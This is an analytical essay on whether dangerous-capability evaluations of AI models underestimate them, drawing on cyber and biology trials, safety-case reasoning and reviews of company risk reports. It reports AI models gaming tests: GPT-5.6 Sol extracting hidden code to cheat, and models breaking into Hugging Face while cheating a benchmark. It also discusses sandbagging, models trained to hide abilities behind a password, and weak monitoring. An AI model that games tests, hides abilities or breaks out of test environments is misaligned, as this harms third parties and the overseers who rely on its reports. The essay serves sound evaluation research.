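RAND's comparison of chatbot users with newer agents shows how hard it is to separate the two. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the human side of the comparison, a randomised trial with 157 people run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial found no statistically significant benefit from AI in completing whole attacks. Half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused by a model.

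RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It reported in June 2026 that the agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person stepped in only when a process got stuck. In one case, a model used progress that an earlier model had left on the target, which made that run easier than a fresh start.

Between these tests, newer models had replaced the old ones, and the models now ran commands themselves instead of advising a person who might misunderstand or give up. To separate the two effects, RAND would need to run the 2025 models in Claude Code on the same challenges.

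Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, using 17 new challenges from a university contest. They ran three Claude models in four harnesses and allowed up to three attempts per challenge. The numbers solved were as follows.

| Harness | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 1 | 2 | 3 |
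| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Proprietary security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

The strongest combination of model and harness solves 11 more challenges than the weakest. Upgrading only the model adds two, upgrading only the harness adds two, and the other seven require both. So no fixed share of the progress can be attributed to elicitation. A good harness matters most when the model is strong enough to use it, as Glazunov and Brand had found with Naptime.

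The contest also suggests that RAND's chatbot format held the 2025 models back. The human teams could use the same three models through a chat assistant, yet the best autonomous agent outscored all but one team. Tang and colleagues blame poor prompting and missing context for much of the human teams' trouble. Opus 4.1, which RAND's participants had used as a chatbot, solved eight of the 17 challenges when run in Claude Code.

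Even the best agent did not show everything it could do. On one challenge, it wasted its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. Its developers later gave it occasional help on the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two of them.

Better models still matter a great deal. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* measured how far models got in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With the same 10-million-token budget, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, 9.8. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%. That is a large gain for a change that takes no skill, but much smaller than the nearly sixfold gain from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6.

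By 2026, AI agents could do well in many contests with a very simple setup. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a player from the firm who competed alone at BSidesSF in 2025 and came fifth. A year later, the same player gave Claude Code a one-line prompt, and it solved almost every challenge. Sixteen teams solved them all, and the fastest ran several models at once while another model passed discoveries between them. This fits Ladish's 2024 prediction that later models would need less scaffolding, although better harnesses still made the leading teams faster. Agents still could not solve most challenges at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON.

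### From flags to real attacks

Include Security contrasts the small programs in CTFs with professional security testing, where a system may have millions of lines of code and an apparent flaw may turn out to be intended behaviour. Testers must also write reports and stay within the limits agreed with the client. Criminals don't have to do either, so some of what makes professional testing hard for AI would not hold back an attacker.

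More importantly, most CTFs lack active defence, such as detecting an intrusion, blocking it or changing passwords. RAND recommends adding defenders who can detect and counter attacks, and notes that AI may be helping real defenders too. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated networks are closer to a real attack than single puzzles are, but they are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts under those conditions.

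CAI's results outside the competitions depended heavily on the type of task. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared CAI, which sometimes had human help, with the fastest human on each of a set of Hack The Box tasks. CAI was faster on 15 of 18 individual challenges but on only one of 11 complete machines, where an attacker has to chain several weaknesses together. The developers point out that people compete much harder on the machines, so the human times there were harder to beat.

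The researchers also had people without a security background use CAI for a week to look for flaws in real companies' systems, and the group reported six. The companies' reporting platforms marked two as duplicates, classed one as merely informative and rejected another. A duplicate earns no bounty because someone has already reported the flaw, but an attacker could still use the flaw until the company fixes it.

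## What does this mean when a company says its model is low-risk?

When a company calls its model low-risk, it needs an argument that leads from test scores to a conclusion about harm. Safety researchers call a structured argument of this kind, together with its evidence, a safety case. The part that relies on the model's weakness is the inability argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

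1. The model failed a test of some dangerous ability, such as breaking into a network.
2. The testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could.
3. Therefore an attacker cannot use the model to do the harm.

The argument also assumes that the test is no harder than the real task. Under-elicitation is an objection to the second premise. GPT-4o failed most of the InterCode-CTF puzzles in Palisade's old harness and solved 93% in the new one. A tester who had stopped at the old harness would have reported the failures accurately but underestimated what the model could do.

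Let B be the best score the testers obtained, D the score at which the model becomes dangerous, and g the most that an attacker could add with a better setup. The inability argument works only if

B + g < D.

A company can measure its model's test scores, and it uses judgement to decide what score would indicate danger. It can leave a safety margin by acting when scores are still well below that threshold. But it cannot tell how large the margin should be without some estimate of how much the tests underestimate the model, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can make one.

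### Can testers put a limit on g?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests that only observe what a model does cannot show that it lacks a dangerous ability. They see no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model, because more training or a new kind of harness could always turn a failure into a success. Breaking the dangerous task into parts does not solve this, because a model that narrowly fails each part might learn what it is missing from material it reads while doing the whole task.

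Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about deliberate misuse, and accept that testing for it could work in principle. Testers need to find only what people can get out of the model, and a company can give them advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version without safety training or the ability to train the model further on the dangerous task. Their claim that tests cannot set upper limits is therefore about everything a model might do, and does not rule out finding a limit on what a particular group of attackers could do with it.

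Redwood Research says such a limit requires testers who are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, outnumbers the likely pool of lone terrorists and is probably more skilled. The worldwide community of people who tinker with AI models is more skilled still, but the contractors can read the methods it publishes.

The company must also repeat its tests as methods improve and be able to act on the results, which it can do while the model runs only on its own servers. Once it has published the weights, it would have to anticipate every improvement that outside researchers might make, and Redwood thinks a developer probably cannot do that. A low score can therefore be reassuring about amateurs using a model on the company's servers but offer little reassurance about a government using a downloaded copy.

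In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities. They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. On multiple-choice questions, good prompting recovered the ability, but steering, which means altering the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only further training recovered the ability from the models trained to hide it most thoroughly. They found that combining techniques helped, and recommended further training wherever testers can do it.

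The researchers already knew these abilities were there, so they could tell when they had succeeded. A company testing a new model doesn't have that knowledge. Still, the result gives a practical reason to distrust a low score obtained by prompting alone, especially if a thief with the weights could train the model further. The result also matters for outside testers, who can often send prompts but not change the model.

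Some people think g is modest. One participant in a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong estimated that heavy use of extra computing power might be worth 6 to 12 months of AI progress. The AI Security Institute's simulated network attack suggests a somewhat smaller figure. In that test, results improved nearly sixfold between models over 18 months, while a tenfold budget improved them by up to 59%. If the improvement between models came at a steady percentage rate, the larger budget was worth at most about five months of progress.

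An estimate in months would be useful because a company could ask whether next year's model would be dangerous and treat today's with the same caution. But these figures cover only extra computing power, not better harnesses or further training, and a year is a long time when abilities are rising quickly.

### The evidence companies have offered

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their tests in an essay titled *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He accused the companies of under-eliciting their models and of giving outsiders too little information to judge how badly. But his main complaint was that the companies reported results that often looked strong without explaining why those results indicated safety.

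In one case, involving its model o3, OpenAI said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, but had not reached that point. On most of the biology tests OpenAI reported, o3 matched or beat the human experts it was compared with. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI had not explained what kept the model below the dangerous level. This criticism hardly depends on under-elicitation, because o3 had not clearly failed the tests. The scores did not support OpenAI's judgement, though the company may have had good reasons for it.

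Reporting was still uneven later that year. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a framework for what such reports should contain. It recommended more transparency where reporting remained limited.

By 2026, companies were giving outside testers more help. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, access to its raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Each of these makes testers less likely to miss what the model can do, and the guide directly addresses Ladish's worry about poor harnesses.

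GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. METR may underestimate the model if it counts these attempts as failures, because the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with the wrong skill, although finding a vulnerability in the test environment is itself a kind of hacking.

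The tests were also becoming too easy. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff about what the model could do. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

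METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, citing its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field since its release. The lack of reports deserves more weight than it may seem to, because users of a released model try many more prompts and harnesses than any test team can, and some have a strong commercial motive to automate research. Their failure to do so is evidence that g is not enormous. However, a company cannot have this evidence before release, and people who succeed at something harmful may keep quiet about it.

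In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend from earlier models, a little information from Anthropic, and the mistakes it saw the model make, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue in open-ended research.

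For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, published in September, METR relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It ran only a few tests itself. This may be a sensible use of ten working days, but the outside assessment therefore depended largely on how well Anthropic had elicited its own model's capabilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

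### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's next report covered Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased system it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models. Once a model gets nearly everything on a test right, the test cannot measure how much more the model can do, however good the elicitation.

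Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a part on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic first makes an inability argument there, claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Later claims concern the models' alignment and the safeguards around them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

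In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

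The review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They checked its argument but did not search for hidden abilities themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's agreement therefore rests largely on an inability argument, in a setting where under-elicitation is most damaging. Redwood's first condition compares testers with human attackers. If the danger is the model acting on its own, the model is the attacker, and it may find strategies that no tester thought of. It might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Redwood suggests training the model on the dangerous task so that holding back lowers its reward, but a model that sandbags on only a few important tasks may never do so during training, which would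 leave the training with nothing to correct.

A low-risk claim based on what models cannot do also becomes outdated as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models had been low. METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had much better access for this work, but outsiders could not check most of it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

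### Did tests miss the ability behind the Hugging Face hack?

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark, and they used at least three previously unknown security flaws. If tests badly underestimate what AI can do, an event like this should have come as a surprise.

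Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone. Several independent benchmarks had already shown frontier models finding flaws in real software and writing code to exploit them. The AI Security Institute had found that both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, in attacks that would take human experts several working days. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking ability, had seen GPT-5.6 Sol discover new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by the same analyst, says the hack required no jump in ability beyond what was already known about Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

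By mid-2026, several groups using different tests had found roughly the level of hacking ability that later appeared in the real world. This is good evidence that testers don't routinely miss large hacking abilities. Their elicitation may not have been the best possible, but it was good enough to give warning.

This evidence is limited, partly because Epoch published its analysis a day after OpenAI's announcement, when hindsight made the relevant warnings easier to pick out. The analysis also concerns high scores, which Ladish treats as reliable evidence that a model has an ability. A harder test of evaluations would be whether a model that scored low everywhere stayed harmless when skilled attackers tried to use it. Epoch also found that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend in hacking ability, so a forecast based on older models would have been too low even if testers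 had measured the older models perfectly.

The tests did not settle whether the models would attack a real company to get a better score. A company can measure hacking ability correctly and still underestimate the risk if it is wrong about what the model will do, or about whether the test environment will contain it.

### From hacking to biology

Most of the evidence for under-elicitation comes from hacking, which suits AI agents unusually well. The work happens on a computer, and an agent can often retry within seconds and see whether it succeeded, so g can be large.

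Biological work offers fewer of these advantages. An experiment may take days, failures use up materials, and lab work requires manual skill that a chatbot can describe but can't provide. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks.

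The trial measured what people managed to do, which is closer to actual harm than answers to a quiz about viruses. It is therefore serious evidence against treating high scores on biology questions as proof of danger. But a statistically insignificant result does not show that the effect is zero, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. The participants were also novices using models from mid-2025. Their results depended partly on their skill at prompting, and experienced biologists or people with newer models might have done better.

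RAND's hacking trial also found no significant benefit from chatbots, but newer agents then solved the same challenges without much human help, so a finding of no benefit may not hold for newer systems. A similar reversal would be harder in biology as long as a person has to do the physical work. Better elicitation could still improve a model's advice and planning, so biology tests can also underestimate models, but g may be smaller for the hands-on stages than for the stages done on a computer.

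Automated AI research falls between the two. Like hacking, the work is digital, and agents can run many experiments. But a research project often has no clear sign of success, and extra attempts do not help much if the agent cannot tell which result is worth pursuing. METR saw this kind of weakness in Mythos 5.

### Ability and added harm

Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would not be enough to determine how risky it is. In the 2024 interview, Ladish agreed that the harm from a model should be compared with what people can do without it. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little if a novice can find equally good instructions with a search engine. The comparison should also include cost and scale. A model that writes phishing emails no better than a competent person's can still add a lot of harm if it writes thousands of them for almost nothing.

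Who the attacker is matters for the same reason. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a skilled group may find it easier to do the work itself than to get a weaker model to do it. That changes if the model exceeds human ability or makes attacks possible on a scale that people could not manage. So a large g may be harmless when the attackers are experts who gain nothing from the model, while an amateur who is close to succeeding could benefit a great deal from a small one.

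A company can also keep risk low when a model is plainly capable. As of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting access to their models' strongest hacking abilities, and Epoch AI expected that the models' main effect so far had been to help defenders, who were disclosing and patching more serious flaws. Unlike a claim that the model is incapable, this argument for low risk depends on who can use the model, how well the safeguards work and whether the weights stay secure. Better elicitation would test those safeguards as well as the model's skill.

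Comparing the world with and without the model also has a weakness, because the baseline changes as companies release more models. If each company compares its new model with rivals' existing ones, every release may add only a little harm while the total keeps growing. A claim of low added risk is hard to assess unless the company states which tools it assumes attackers already have.
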